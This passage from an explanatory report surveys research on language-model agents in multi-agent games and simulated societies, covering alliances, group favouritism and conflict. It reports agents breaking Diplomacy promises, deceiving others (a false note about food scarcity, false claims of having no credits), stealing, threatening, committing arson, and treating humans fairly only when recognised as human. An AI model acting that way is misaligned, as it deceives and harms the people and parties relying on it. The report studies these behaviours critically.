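In another game, Odd One Out, greed prevents cooperation. The player whose choice differs from the other two takes everything. If C always chooses 0, A and B could average 3/8 each by choosing 0 three quarters of the time. But each would win everything by being the only one to choose 1, so as they learned, both moved towards choosing 1 every time, and C took the whole prize.

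Such situations are common, at least in small games. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 three-player games at random. In 54% of them, a stubborn third player could leave the other two in a position where they would gain by cooperating but had a reason not to, out of greed or fear.

In a toy model of economic competition, learning agents that could make binding contracts with one another about what they would do discovered alliances and outperformed agents that couldn't. The agents needed a way to rely on each other, and contracts provided one that didn't depend on loyalty.

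Human-level agents could also talk, which these agents couldn't. Talking might be enough for two agents to ally in Matching, where neither gains by breaking an agreement to choose 1. It would help less in Odd One Out, where an agent that breaks an agreement to choose 0 takes everything.

### Groups that rarely attack

The Junior High Game gives players more freedom to help or harm one another. Skaggs, Richards and colleagues (2024), in *Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents*, designed it so that each player tries to become popular. In every round, players divide their tokens between keeping them, giving them to others and attacking others. Take two equally popular players who each put all their tokens to one use:

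- If they give everything to each other, each gains 1.3.
- If both keep everything, each gains 0.95.
- If one attacks while the other gives, the attacker gains 2.9 and the victim loses 1.6.
- If one attacks while the other keeps everything, the attack fails.

A popular player's tokens also count for more, so success brings power.

In one game, seven experienced human players had split by the ninth round into groups of four and three, with the members of each group giving tokens to one another. In round 13, a member of the smaller group attacked someone in the larger one, and the victim's friends joined in the retaliation. By round 17 the smaller group was powerless. One member of the larger group then began keeping most of their own tokens, and two of the others eventually attacked that player. All seven could have become popular by giving equally to everyone throughout the game.

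The computer agents in the study by Skaggs and colleagues look for groups in the record of past exchanges, pick one to belong to, and spend tokens on building it up. The researchers tuned the agents' 90 settings over 200 generations of simulated evolution, then mixed the agents with 24 people in 18 games. The agents formed groups and finished almost as popular as the people, but they used 0.08% of their tokens to attack, while the people used 8.4%. Societies with more agents also tended to be richer and more equal.

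These agents had factions, or something close to them, and attacking was both possible and potentially profitable. They still left each other alone, but the peace depended on nobody exploiting it. Skaggs and colleagues put eight of their agents in a society with two "thieves", programmed to find each other and rob the rest:

| Where the eight agents' settings came from | Average popularity of the eight | Average popularity of the thieves |
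|---|---|---|
| Evolution without thieves | 15.7 | 146.6 |
| Evolution alongside thieves | 71.5 | 65.3 |
| Set by hand to retaliate for friends | 262.4 | 13.2 |
| Set by hand, then evolution without thieves | 9.4 | 144.9 |
| Set by hand, then evolution alongside thieves | 19.6 | 125.1 |

Agents that evolved alongside thieves learned to keep all their tokens, which protects them well. Two attackers can overpower one equally popular defender, but by the game's formulas each would gain 0.8, less than the 0.95 from keeping its own tokens. However, agents that keep everything give up the benefits of trade.

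Retaliating on behalf of friends worked far better, but further evolution removed it. The process rewarded each agent for its own popularity, and an agent that attacks a thief spends tokens it could have used for itself, while all eight benefit from a weaker thief. Alliances have the same free-riding problem. Training for individual success may therefore produce agents that are peaceful but can't defend one another, and a society of them would be safe only until two members conspired.

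### Promises in Diplomacy

Betrayal is an ordinary part of the board game Diplomacy. Players negotiate, form alliances and coordinate their plans, but the rules don't bind them to their promises, and they all reveal their troop movements at once.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports professional players' views of two Diplomacy systems from 2022, Diplodocus and Cicero. Diplodocus played a version without talking, in which players must infer one another's intentions from moves on the board. It repeatedly found strategies that experienced people usually avoid, such as using Germany, traditionally a land power, as a naval power early in the game. Cicero negotiated in ordinary language and learned to exploit features of the negotiating phase. Agents can evidently play an alliance game well without a human upbringing, though Cicero learned to use language from human text.

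General-purpose language models also make alliances in Diplomacy, but they often break their promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found, in a preliminary analysis of eight games per model, that the share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. Larger models were not clearly more or less reliable. Models most often broke promises to support an ally or to join an attack.

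These figures probably overstate how treacherous the models are. The analysis also counted indirect violations and failures to act, so a model that forgot to send a promised army would be counted along with one that had planned a betrayal. A player in Diplomacy also wins at its allies' expense, so breaking a promise at the right moment is good play. Still, the results show that a language model's promise can't be taken as a commitment.

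### Retaliation and forgiveness

The prisoner's dilemma offers a simpler test of whether language models keep retaliating after a betrayal. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten-round games against one another and against simple programs. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. Changing the names of the options, their order, or the units of the payoffs made no difference.

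Selfishness explains GPT-4's refusal to forgive a single defection as well as vindictiveness does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a partner that always cooperates earns 5 a round, while cooperating with it earns 3. The game also had a known last round, which undermines the usual reason to cooperate. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected from the first round, before the other player had defected.

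In one condition, the researchers added a single sentence saying that the other player sometimes made mistakes, and GPT-4 did go back to cooperating in round 3.

By contrast, *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A December 2025 study by Huynh and colleagues tested models in the prisoner's dilemma and in games about contributing to a shared good. According to the summary in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), cooperation changed with the incentives and the language of the prompt, and models moved towards defection near the end of a game. The wording of the game could matter as much as the choice of model.

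The structural explanation predicts sensitivity to incentives and to the last round, but not to wording, since the payoffs stay the same. Sensitivity to wording also makes these results hard to extend to newer systems. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and an agent in a real port would work from much longer instructions than a bare table of payoffs.

### Choosing a team

With more than two agents, each also has to decide whom to work with. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave this choice to six agents that answered questions in teams. Two ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3, all 2024 versions. In each round, one agent could switch teams or leave to work alone. Guo and colleagues counted the outcome as stable if no single agent would choose to move.

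The experiment covered 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods. When agents were simply asked which team they preferred, they reached a stable division 41.8% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and a prompt that led them through each team's skills, gaps and coordination costs raised it to 73.2%. Random assignment produced a stable division 28.3% of the time, and a rule that put each agent wherever its immediate share was highest did so 52.1% of the time.

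In the dispute over crane hours, alliances broke up because someone could always make a better offer, whereas these teams broke up because agents' preferences were inconsistent. In one episode, an agent kept joining and leaving the same team because it gave different answers to the same question. Guo and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on consistent preferences than on good judgement.

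The scoring rule that Guo and colleagues used suggests that they may have measured little besides the agents' consistency. A team's value is its average best score across three skills, minus a coordination penalty that rises quickly with team size, and members share this value equally. With the published scores, an agent working alone gets between 0.51 and 0.57, while a team member gets at most 0.19, so agents that maximised their share would never have formed a team. Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so a division into teams could count as stable even if every agent would have received a larger share by leaving.

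The test also considers only one agent moving at a time, so it can't detect when two agents would both gain by leaving together. And the teams had nobody to fight. The study is useful evidence that language models can be fickle partners, but it has little bearing on factions.

### Theft and cooperation in an open world

Agents could fight in *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world built by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. Twenty agents, all running the same DeepSeek model, started on a 50-by-50 grid. They needed food to survive and could live for at most 100 steps. They could send messages, have offspring, and give energy to a neighbour or steal it from one. They could also leave written notes that outlasted them. The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each and had Claude models label what the agents did.

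Agents often shared energy and organised joint work, and rarely attacked, deceived or killed one another. They behaved this way even though most versions gave them personality traits, including dominance and a tendency to exploit others, partly to offset the cooperative habits that developers train into language models.

There were exceptions. In one run, an agent called being11 repeatedly took energy from being14, which took some back and threatened further countermeasures. Being11 then logged the thefts and moved away to avoid conflict. Another agent left a note claiming that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted the south to itself. Late in another run, agents wrote notes, some ordering every agent to report to a "command hub" and others calling for independence. A later note included a threat to destroy those who collaborated without permission.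 That exchange resembles a political struggle, though a written threat is not an attack.

When agents couldn't see notes that others had left, they shared less, and the labelling models recorded about 12 aggressive acts per 100 agents, the highest rate in any version of the world. The notes held food locations, plans and rules for sharing, so agents without them had less to help them coordinate.

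The other change was to make food plentiful. Aggression between individuals rose to about 9 acts per 100 agents, and groups showed more aggression, territorial conflict and dominance than in any other version. This doesn't fit well with the idea that agents fight because resources are scarce. The researchers suggest that agents could defend territory instead of cooperating because they were well fed. But those agents also dealt more often with agents outside their own group, so they had more chances to clash, and they remembered 20 steps instead of one. Agents with the longer memory and scarce food were less aggressive, so memory alone doesn't explain the result, but it is hard to separate the causes with five runs of each version.

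The groups are less like factions than they first appear. On average, 41% of agents in the same community read a given note, compared with 6% of agents outside it. Agents find notes by moving around the grid, so neighbours would tend to read the same ones even without loyalty to each other. The researchers identified the communities with a program that grouped agents by how much they interacted, counting thefts as well as gifts, so two agents that repeatedly robbed each other could be placed in the same community.

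### Tribes that never met

Two papers from George Washington University make the stronger claim that AI agents competing for a scarce resource form "tribes". In the first, Mori and Johnson used a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which a bar is pleasant only if few enough people go. Three or four language-model agents repeatedly decided whether to ask for a unit of a resource such as power. Asking was the right choice if the number of requests stayed within capacity; otherwise, holding back was.

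When four agents shared a system with capacity for two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8%. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to ask for capacity, at least three would have asked, overloading the system, in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson conclude that smarter agents can do worse because they form tribes.

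The evidence doesn't support the claim that the agents formed tribes. Across 43 runs, Mori and Johnson measured how often each of 154 agents asked, how often it succeeded and a few other habits. A statistical program then sorted the agents into three clusters: "Aggressive" (27.3%), "Conservative" (24.7%) and "Opportunistic" (48.1%). Agents from different runs could share a cluster without ever having encountered each other. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them that the other players were language models. They had no way to side with one another, so the clusters are types of behaviour rather than factions.

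Much of that behaviour came from the prompts, which gave most agents a personality such as "cautious" or "optimistic". In runs with three agents and capacity for one, three optimists overloaded the system 89% of the time, compared with 25% for three cautious agents. Optimists mostly ended up in the Opportunistic cluster, and cautious agents in the Conservative one.

The difference between large and small models is also uncertain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs differed in personalities and in the method of adding randomness, as well as in model size. Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. If four agents overload a system with capacity for two in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must contribute to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with large models fell into the Aggressive cluster, whose members averaged 20.6%.

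The coin toss is also a demanding standard, because the game didn't reward agents for preventing overloads. An agent that held back won only when the system failed. If all four agents chose independently and each asked about 65% of the time, asking and holding back would be equally rewarding, and the system would overload in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it slightly less often. Self-interest could explain their result without tribes or faulty reasoning.

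The follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), used seven agents built on very small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model received a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next one. Separate code converted the prediction into a probability that the resource would have room, then adjusted that probability to the agent's disposition. If the probability was 80%, a "follower" would request the resource with probability 80% and an "anti-follower" with probability 20%.

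Another layer of code created the tribes. It gave agents a level of loyalty to their tribe, let them defect when loyalty fell too low, and sent them to the tribe with the most similar disposition. The seven agents usually settled into two opposed tribes of three, with one agent on its own. Johnson says it is still an open question whether agents would form such groups unaided. The experiment therefore tests how programmed tribes behave.

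In a version with 15 agents, adding tribes reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when the resource could serve 40% of the agents, but increased them by 8.9 points when it could serve 67%. Johnson attributes this to tribes limiting how many agents act together. Seven agents that all act alike can suddenly demand seven units, while two opposed tribes of three tend to offset each other. When capacity is ample, the same division keeps demand from adjusting to it.

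Johnson also reports that some tribe members prospered as the system failed. With capacity for only one agent, the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet followers in tribes won 84.2% of the time. However, an agent also "won" by holding back during an overload. Since only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, those followers must have won at least 75.7% of rounds by staying away from the resource rather than by taking it.

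The two papers still support one claim, that similar agents can overload a shared resource without any loyalty or ill will. Suppose four agents share a resource with room for two, and each asks for it half the time. If they choose independently, they overload it in 31.25% of rounds. If they reason so much alike that they always make the same choice, all four ask together in 50% of rounds and overload it each time, although average demand is the same. Agents can also overload a resource even when their requests are not correlated, if they all ask too often. That seems to be what happened with the three optimists, whose requests were very frequent but almost uncorrelated from round to round.

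In the port, a dozen agents built on the same model might all decide that early morning was the best time to use a crane. The resulting jam could cost as much as sabotage, and a shipping firm that kept losing its slot might suspect the others of working together against it. A queue or a lottery would solve the problem, but a treaty between the firms would not, because they had no quarrel to settle.

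## Experiments on group loyalty among language-model agents

Researchers have tested group loyalty by giving language-model agents visible group labels and checking whether they side with agents that carry the same label. This is different from agents jamming a crane because they think alike, since those agents aren't taking sides. In the port, the most likely label would be the name of a system's developer.

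### Voting with visible labels

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents play two voting games. The agents ran on small open-weight models from up to five families, including Gemma and Qwen.

In Leader Election, each agent votes for a leader in every round and sends its vote and a short message to two agents it chooses. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, each agent votes to remove another, and removal requires about two thirds of the agents to name the same target. The group succeeds if it shrinks to the size of its smallest family before time runs out. Neither game has a right answer or rewards agents for helping their own family.

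Some groups saw no labels, and others saw every agent's true model family. In a third version, the researchers shuffled the labels and told every agent that it belonged to the wrong family. Agents that recognised their own family by writing style should still have sided with it, while agents that followed the labels should have sided with those given the same false label.

Del Giudice and colleagues looked for factions by counting how often one agent's vote followed another's. They recorded a match when agent A told agent B that it was voting for C and B voted for C in the next round. A program sorted the agents into clusters with many matches inside each. The researchers then scored how well the clusters fitted the labels, from about 0 for a fit no better than chance to 1 for a perfect fit. They also compared matches between agents that shared a label with matches between agents that didn't,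 and counted a setting as factional only if both measures passed their statistical tests.

| What the agents saw | What the clusters are compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True labels | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled labels | Labels shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled labels | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

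Factions formed in all 24 settings with true or shuffled labels and in none of the 12 without labels. When the labels were shuffled, the clusters matched the false labels and mostly didn't match the true families. The two exceptions were in groups of nine with families of unequal size, where the researchers couldn't give every agent a false label without keeping one whole family together. Factions also formed in every setting where colours replaced family names, so the reputation of the names can't be the cause.

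The agents seem to have accepted whatever label they got. When the researchers asked falsely labeled models which family they belonged to, 78% of the answers gave the false label. In one election, a Qwen agent labeled "Gpt" told another "Gpt" agent that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence."

Del Giudice and colleagues compared the unlabelled groups' clusters only with the true model families, so these groups may have split along other lines. The measure also depends partly on whom agents chose to write to, because two agents that never exchanged a message couldn't produce a match. Some of the clustering might therefore come from agents talking mostly to others with the same label rather than from refusing to agree with agents who had a different one.

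Visible labels also made the groups worse at the games. The average success rate fell from 96% without labels to 81% with true labels, leaving out Exclusion with 25 agents, which almost no group won. The largest fall was in Exclusion with 12 agents, from 82.5% to 50%. On average, groups with labels took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text.

The researchers then gave groups difficult science questions and submitted the elected leader's answer as the group's. Groups of nine answered 82% of the questions correctly without labels and 75% with them. In one game, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. A round later it adopted the wrong answer itself, which the group eventually submitted.

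### How a label can block agreement

The rules of Exclusion help explain why labels were harmful. Suppose nine agents, three with each of three labels, must reduce their number to three. Removing the first agent takes six votes, exactly the number held by the agents with any two labels. If those six ally, they can remove all three agents with the third label. That leaves three agents on each side, and the next removal takes four votes. If everyone keeps voting with their own label, neither side can remove anyone, and the group fails.

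Groups of nine with true labels still won 89% of their Exclusion games, so agents must often have voted with others who had different labels. But the example shows that an agent can get its group stuck without disliking outsiders, just by using the label as an easy way to decide whom to vote with. The agents knew almost nothing else about one another at the start, so the label may have mattered more here than it would among firms that have dealt with each other for a long time.

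The agents may also have thought they had something to gain. The instructions for Exclusion told each agent "You WIN the game" if few enough agents remained, but didn't specify whether those already removed would share the win. An agent could reasonably have taken removal as a loss and looked for allies. In Leader Election, only the winner would speak to humans and pass on their orders, which the agents could have seen as a prize.

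Removing an agent is the closest this experiment comes to violence, and the rules required every agent to vote for a removal in every round. The game can therefore show whom agents target when forced to choose someone, but not whether they would attack anyone if they were free not to.

### When favouritism has a price

An agent loses nothing directly by voting for another agent with the same label. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, by the MIT researcher Yujiao Chen, tested whether agents still favour their group when they lose something by doing so. The study covered 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, usually with eight agents in two groups named after colours or shapes.

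In one task, an agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider, and keeps nothing. In the other, the agent can also keep points for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to the insider minus those it gave to the outsider.

Among the 12 models that showed a clear effect, a bare label produced a median gap of about 6 points when agents could not keep any points themselves, and about 2 points when they could. The results also depended on the prompt's wording. The original prompt told agents that they would receive nothing either way, and they gave all ten points to one side in between 54% and 58% of answers. When Chen deleted only that sentence, the share fell to 25%.

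The gap between what insiders and outsiders received fell from 6 points to 2 partly because agents in the costly task kept some points and had fewer to divide. In one version, they kept about four of their ten points and gave the insider roughly 2.6 more than the outsider. That gap is about 43% of what they gave away, compared with 62% for GPT-4.1 mini in the costless task. The label mattered less when agents could keep points, but the change was smaller than the raw points suggest.

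The behaviour agents had seen in others had a larger effect. Before the test, agents divided points with one another for ten rounds, and each kept a log of what it had given and received. In the costly task, this history increased favouritism by 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect grew with the number of rounds and extended to newcomers, as long as they carried a label.

Agents with a history also kept fewer points for themselves, which left them more to divide and could widen the gap even if their preferences stayed the same. Some models were sensitive to wording. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero. The effect persisted under every wording on nine stronger models, and Chen claims a strong effect only for those.

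### Histories written by the researcher

The better evidence that behaviour matters comes from histories that Chen wrote, which controlled what each agent saw. In one, each group favoured its own members. In another, everybody divided the points equally. In a third, the agent's own group favoured the outsiders. In the last, each group again favoured its own members, but the particular insider in the test had been stingy to the agent and the outsider had been generous.

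The table gives the resulting favouritism in points out of ten. A negative number means that the outsider got more.

| | Each group favoured itself | Everyone shared equally | Own group favoured outsiders | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
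| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Favoritism toward the models' own group nearly disappeared when everyone shared equally, and all 18 models gave outsiders more after seeing their own group do so. An attachment to the group should have survived these two histories, the second and third, at least in part. In the last column, the four smallest OpenAI models still sided with their group, while the 11 stronger ones preferred the generous outsider.

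Chen describes the agents as conforming to their group's behaviour, but some of them may instead have been repaying favours. If each group favours itself, an agent's own group has treated it better than outsiders have. Yamagishi raised the same possibility about the teenagers in Tajfel's experiments.

Another scripted test helps to separate these explanations because it showed agents only their own past allocations, so they had no favours to repay. On 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, a record of having favoured insiders still led to a gap of 4.5 to 8.2 points. These agents were apparently continuing a pattern, so repayment can't be the whole explanation. Astra and Opus 5.5 hardly responded to a record of their own favouritism, and Sonnet 5.5 responded only weakly. When Astra and Sonnet saw only what others had done, they favoured insiders by 5.0 and 3.6 points, which could reflect either conformity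 to others or repayment.

### Imitation and missing controls

Language models' training data includes descriptions of Tajfel's minimal group experiments, so an agent that favours its group might only be reproducing a published result. Chen cites Barrie and Törnberg's argument that researchers can't tell whether seemingly spontaneous behaviour in societies of language-model agents comes from leaked training data. Chen replies that an agent reproducing Tajfel's result would not follow its own group in starting to favour outsiders.

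This is a good reply to the charge of recitation, but a weaker one to the broader worry about imitation. Training on text teaches a model to continue patterns, and a log full of unequal gifts is a pattern. In a real port, agents that kept excluding outsiders would still harm them, whatever the cause. But this behaviour would be easier to interrupt than a lasting loyalty, because a different log would lead to different behaviour.

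Missing controls are another problem. Zhou and colleagues found that 90% of studies of language-model societies broke at least one of Zhou's principles of validity, according to Chen. The claim that group bias persists after researchers hide the group labels is one example, because agents may remember who belonged to which group. When Chen hid the labels and also gave the candidates new names, this apparent bias fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

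### Why the two studies disagree

Del Giudice and colleagues found that labels split groups in every setting, while Chen found that labels did little by themselves once favouritism required a sacrifice. That difference in stakes probably explains much of the difference in results. Agents in the Del Giudice study gave up nothing directly by voting with others who shared their label, and labels also had large effects in Chen's task where favouritism required no sacrifice. Factions did make the Del Giudice groups fail more often, but that harm came later and affected everyone.

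The voting games also lasted many rounds. If agents leaned slightly towards their own label at first, they would have produced a record of this, and Chen's results suggest that most models would follow it. The label could then have started a split that the agents' own behaviour widened. Neither experiment tested this directly.

The results also depend on the model. Astra (OpenAI's flagship), Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 showed no label effect in the costless task, and they still divided points almost exactly equally after ten live rounds. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies. Del Giudice and colleagues tested only small open-weight models, so their results don't show whether these three would split over a label in the voting games. Small size can't fully explain label effects, though, because GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the stronger models, had a label effect of 9.6 points in the costless task.

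Astra seems to have stayed fair because it opened each game with an equal split and then followed the equal record this created. But it clearly favoured its own group when Chen gave it a record of groups favouring themselves. A port full of such agents might therefore remain free of favouritism until older systems, or owners with grudges, created a factional record for them to follow. Opus 5.5 would be harder to draw into favouritism, since it copied generosity towards outsiders much more readily than favouritism towards its own group.

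In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 100 agents that had arbitrary group labels and learned opinions from one another. Agents came to trust those who agreed with them and moved away from the opinions of those they distrusted. Even without group bias, this divided the population into two camps, which were unrelated to the labels. The camps lined up with the labels when the researchers made enough agents sufficiently biased towards their own group.

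These agents are mathematical models, but the rule they follow seems to describe language models reasonably well. When Caticha and colleagues tested the rule on one language model, its opinions moved in the predicted direction in 95% of measurements and its trust did so in 86%. The researchers supplied the group bias, so the simulation shows what such a bias can do to a population but not where it would come from.

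### Betrayal, punishment and leaving a group

A faction has to survive quarrels and outside offers. Chen tested this by adding five scripted rounds in which either the other group robbed and excluded the agent's group, or two members of the agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along.

An attack by the other group didn't reliably make agents more loyal. Favouritism rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o, fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1 and showed no general trend across models. Some models already gave everything to insiders, so their measured favouritism couldn't rise. Astra reported feeling much closer to its group after an attack, but it still treated unfamiliar members no better than unfamiliar outsiders.

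Mistreatment by the agent's own group had a much clearer effect. Agents running on 12 of the 15 OpenAI models largely stopped giving points even to group members who had taken no active part in the mistreatment, and mostly kept the points rather than giving them to the other side. On 14 of the models, 92% to 100% of agents left their group when they could do so by giving up 3 of their 10 points.

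Agents also held grudges, but against individuals. On most models, a victim gave its persecutors almost nothing, even when the alternative was giving to an outsider. On the stronger models, this continued after an apology or the return of the stolen points. The victim's treatment of the rest of the group recovered best when the other members publicly reprimanded the offenders. On GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism towards the group eventually reached 2.3 points with no response, 6.1 after an apology and 9.3 after a reprimand.

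This resembles Fearon and Laitin's model, in which groups keep the peace by punishing their own members. In another of Chen's tests, after a group member cheated, other agents stopped giving to the cheat but treated the rest of the group much as before. Such restraint could prevent one offence from turning into a feud, but the test concerned blame within an agent's own group, whereas a feud depends on blaming a whole rival group for what one member did.

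Agents rarely left groups with a good record. Chen gave each agent a free chance to switch to another group, including richer ones. No agents accepted on eight of the 15 models, and at most 10% did on another six. The agents mostly explained that their own group had treated them well. But Chen's offer promised no share of the richer group's wealth, so it didn't test whether these agents would refuse the kind of bribe that broke up alliances in the dispute over the cranes.

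Agents changed groups more often when invited than when simply given the chance to move. When the richest other group invited them to join, 93% of agents on GPT-4o accepted, but at most 3% did on six models that included GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. After changing groups, agents on 14 of the 15 models favoured strangers with their new label over strangers with their old one, which suggests that they had little lasting loyalty to the label itself.

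### Humans as the other group

Divisions among AI agents would matter less to people if the agents' strongest preference were for one another over humans. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested for such a preference with 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to reward or penalise two others, and received nothing from the choice.

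In one version, the options ranged from 18 points for the insider and 6 for the outsider, through 12 each, to 7 for the insider and 18 for the outsider. With two groups of agents, the average choice was close to 15 for the insider and 9 for the outsider. When both recipients came from the same group, the average was close to an equal split.

In another version, an agent could give an insider 19 points while taking 14 from an outsider. One agent did so and explained that it wanted to support its own group. The agents were less biased in a version where favouring an insider took more points from the outsider than it gave the insider. That looks more like favouritism than a wish to do harm, since agents that wanted to hurt outsiders should have found that version more attractive.

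The bias disappeared when Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, and returned when they made the agents doubt this. The researchers conclude that the model has learned a norm of treating people fairly but applies it only while it believes it is dealing with people.

The experiment is weak evidence of solidarity among AIs, though. The prompts described every agent as a student at a boarding school, with a name, an age and interests, so an agent playing that role had no obvious reason to think of itself as an AI. The instructions also told agents that their final outcome would depend on what others gave them. When Karp and colleagues removed that dependence, their human subjects stopped showing the bias, but Wang and colleagues didn't try this with their agents.

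The agents also gave up nothing by their choices, and labels had much less influence in Chen's study when agents could keep what they didn't give. Even so, the finding suggests how trouble could start in the port. An agent that treats people well only when it recognises them as human could treat a human manager badly if it mistook the manager's messages for those of another firm's software.

### Threats to safety and threats to identity

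The experiment that came closest to open hostility used a simulated town. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) divided 25 agents with distinct personalities into two arbitrary groups and let them plan, move around and talk for three simulated days. The researchers set the agents' feelings about the other group by repeatedly inserting statements into their memories.

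The researchers told some agents that they felt physically threatened or feared for their resources, others that they felt a threat to their values and traditions, a third set that they felt both threats, and a fourth that they felt neither. In the researchers' statistical model, the threat to safety and resources had about twice as large an effect on hostile acts as the threat to values. When agents felt both, the threat to values added almost nothing. If group identity were the main cause of hostility, the threat to values should have had the strongest effect.

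The threat to identity made agents more biased towards their own group, and that bias made them more hostile when they perceived no material threat. This is close to Brewer's account of how people's group loyalty turns into hatred.

Agents sometimes met members of the other group peacefully without being instructed to, and they were less hostile in the hour after these meetings. Separating the groups reduced the total number of hostile acts, but when one group had 80% of the agents, separation concentrated the hostility in that majority. Hateful language didn't predict more hostile acts later.

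None of this shows that agents would come to feel threatened on their own. Abdurahman and colleagues told some agents that they felt threatened and told the rest that they didn't, so no agents in the town were left to form their own view of the other group. They also chose Mistral models because more popular systems such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility. In the published example of a hostile act, a character in a story the model is writing interrupts a meeting, denounces the other group and shouts, which is very different from sabotage.

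The researchers did find evidence that the threats affected more than the agents' choice of words. They identified patterns of activity in the model that corresponded to each kind of threat and to hostility. When they strengthened the hostility pattern, the average hostility of the model's responses rose from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Strengthening the threat patterns also increased hostility, but much less.

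This makes it less likely that the agents were only repeating phrases from their instructions. It doesn't show that the structure of their situation made them hostile, because the experiment changed what they believed about their safety and resources but not what they stood to lose. Since false beliefs were enough to produce hostility, a mistaken report about a rival's plans could mislead an agent in the port, which might then act with hostility towards a firm that had no intention of harming it.

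## What agents have done in groups outside short experiments

The agents in that simulated town felt threatened because researchers had told them so. Other projects have left agents together for weeks to form their own opinions of one another. In one case, hundreds of agents organised themselves without their developer's permission.

### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. All five towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions.

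Agents spent credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out. They could earn credits, give them away or steal them. They could also punch one another, burn buildings and pass laws by a 70% vote.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crime | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | None | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini | 10 | Rose throughout | Moderately active |
| Grok | 0 | Frequent violence and arson | A few proposals |
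| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most active, with much disagreement |

All the agents in the Grok town died within four days, after 183 crimes by Fortune's count (2026). That doesn't mean they killed each other, because agents could die only if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. The GPT-5-mini agents also died out, while committing hardly any crimes.

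The prompts encouraged some of the violence. Each agent had to maintain an "influence" level, and the instructions listed punching and intimidating others as ways to raise it. The instructions also described physical violence as criminal. The "conflict mediator" had orders to manufacture conflict, and the "resource strategist" could use its wealth to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals." But the Claude agents had the same instructions and committed no crimes, so the prompts can't explain the differences between towns.

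Incentives alone can't explain them either, because every town had the same incentives. The models seem to have had different dispositions from the start. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same general pattern, but they report detailed figures for only one run per town. They also used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

The Claude agents committed no crimes, but they sometimes lied. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which one of them begged for credits and falsely claimed to have none, more than in any other town.

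### Feuds between individuals

The fights that Akkil and colleagues describe were mostly personal. In the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched one called Anchor, who hit back at once. About an hour later, a third agent, Flora, robbed Anchor, and Anchor threatened to get the whole town to pursue Flora. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day, but the paper describes chains of retaliation rather than rival camps.

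In the mixed town, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 recorded violations. Flora burned the home of Kade, a Claude agent, twice, and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only violations in over 4,000 actions. (The paper gives two totals for Flora's fires, 28 and 56, so the exact counts need some caution.)

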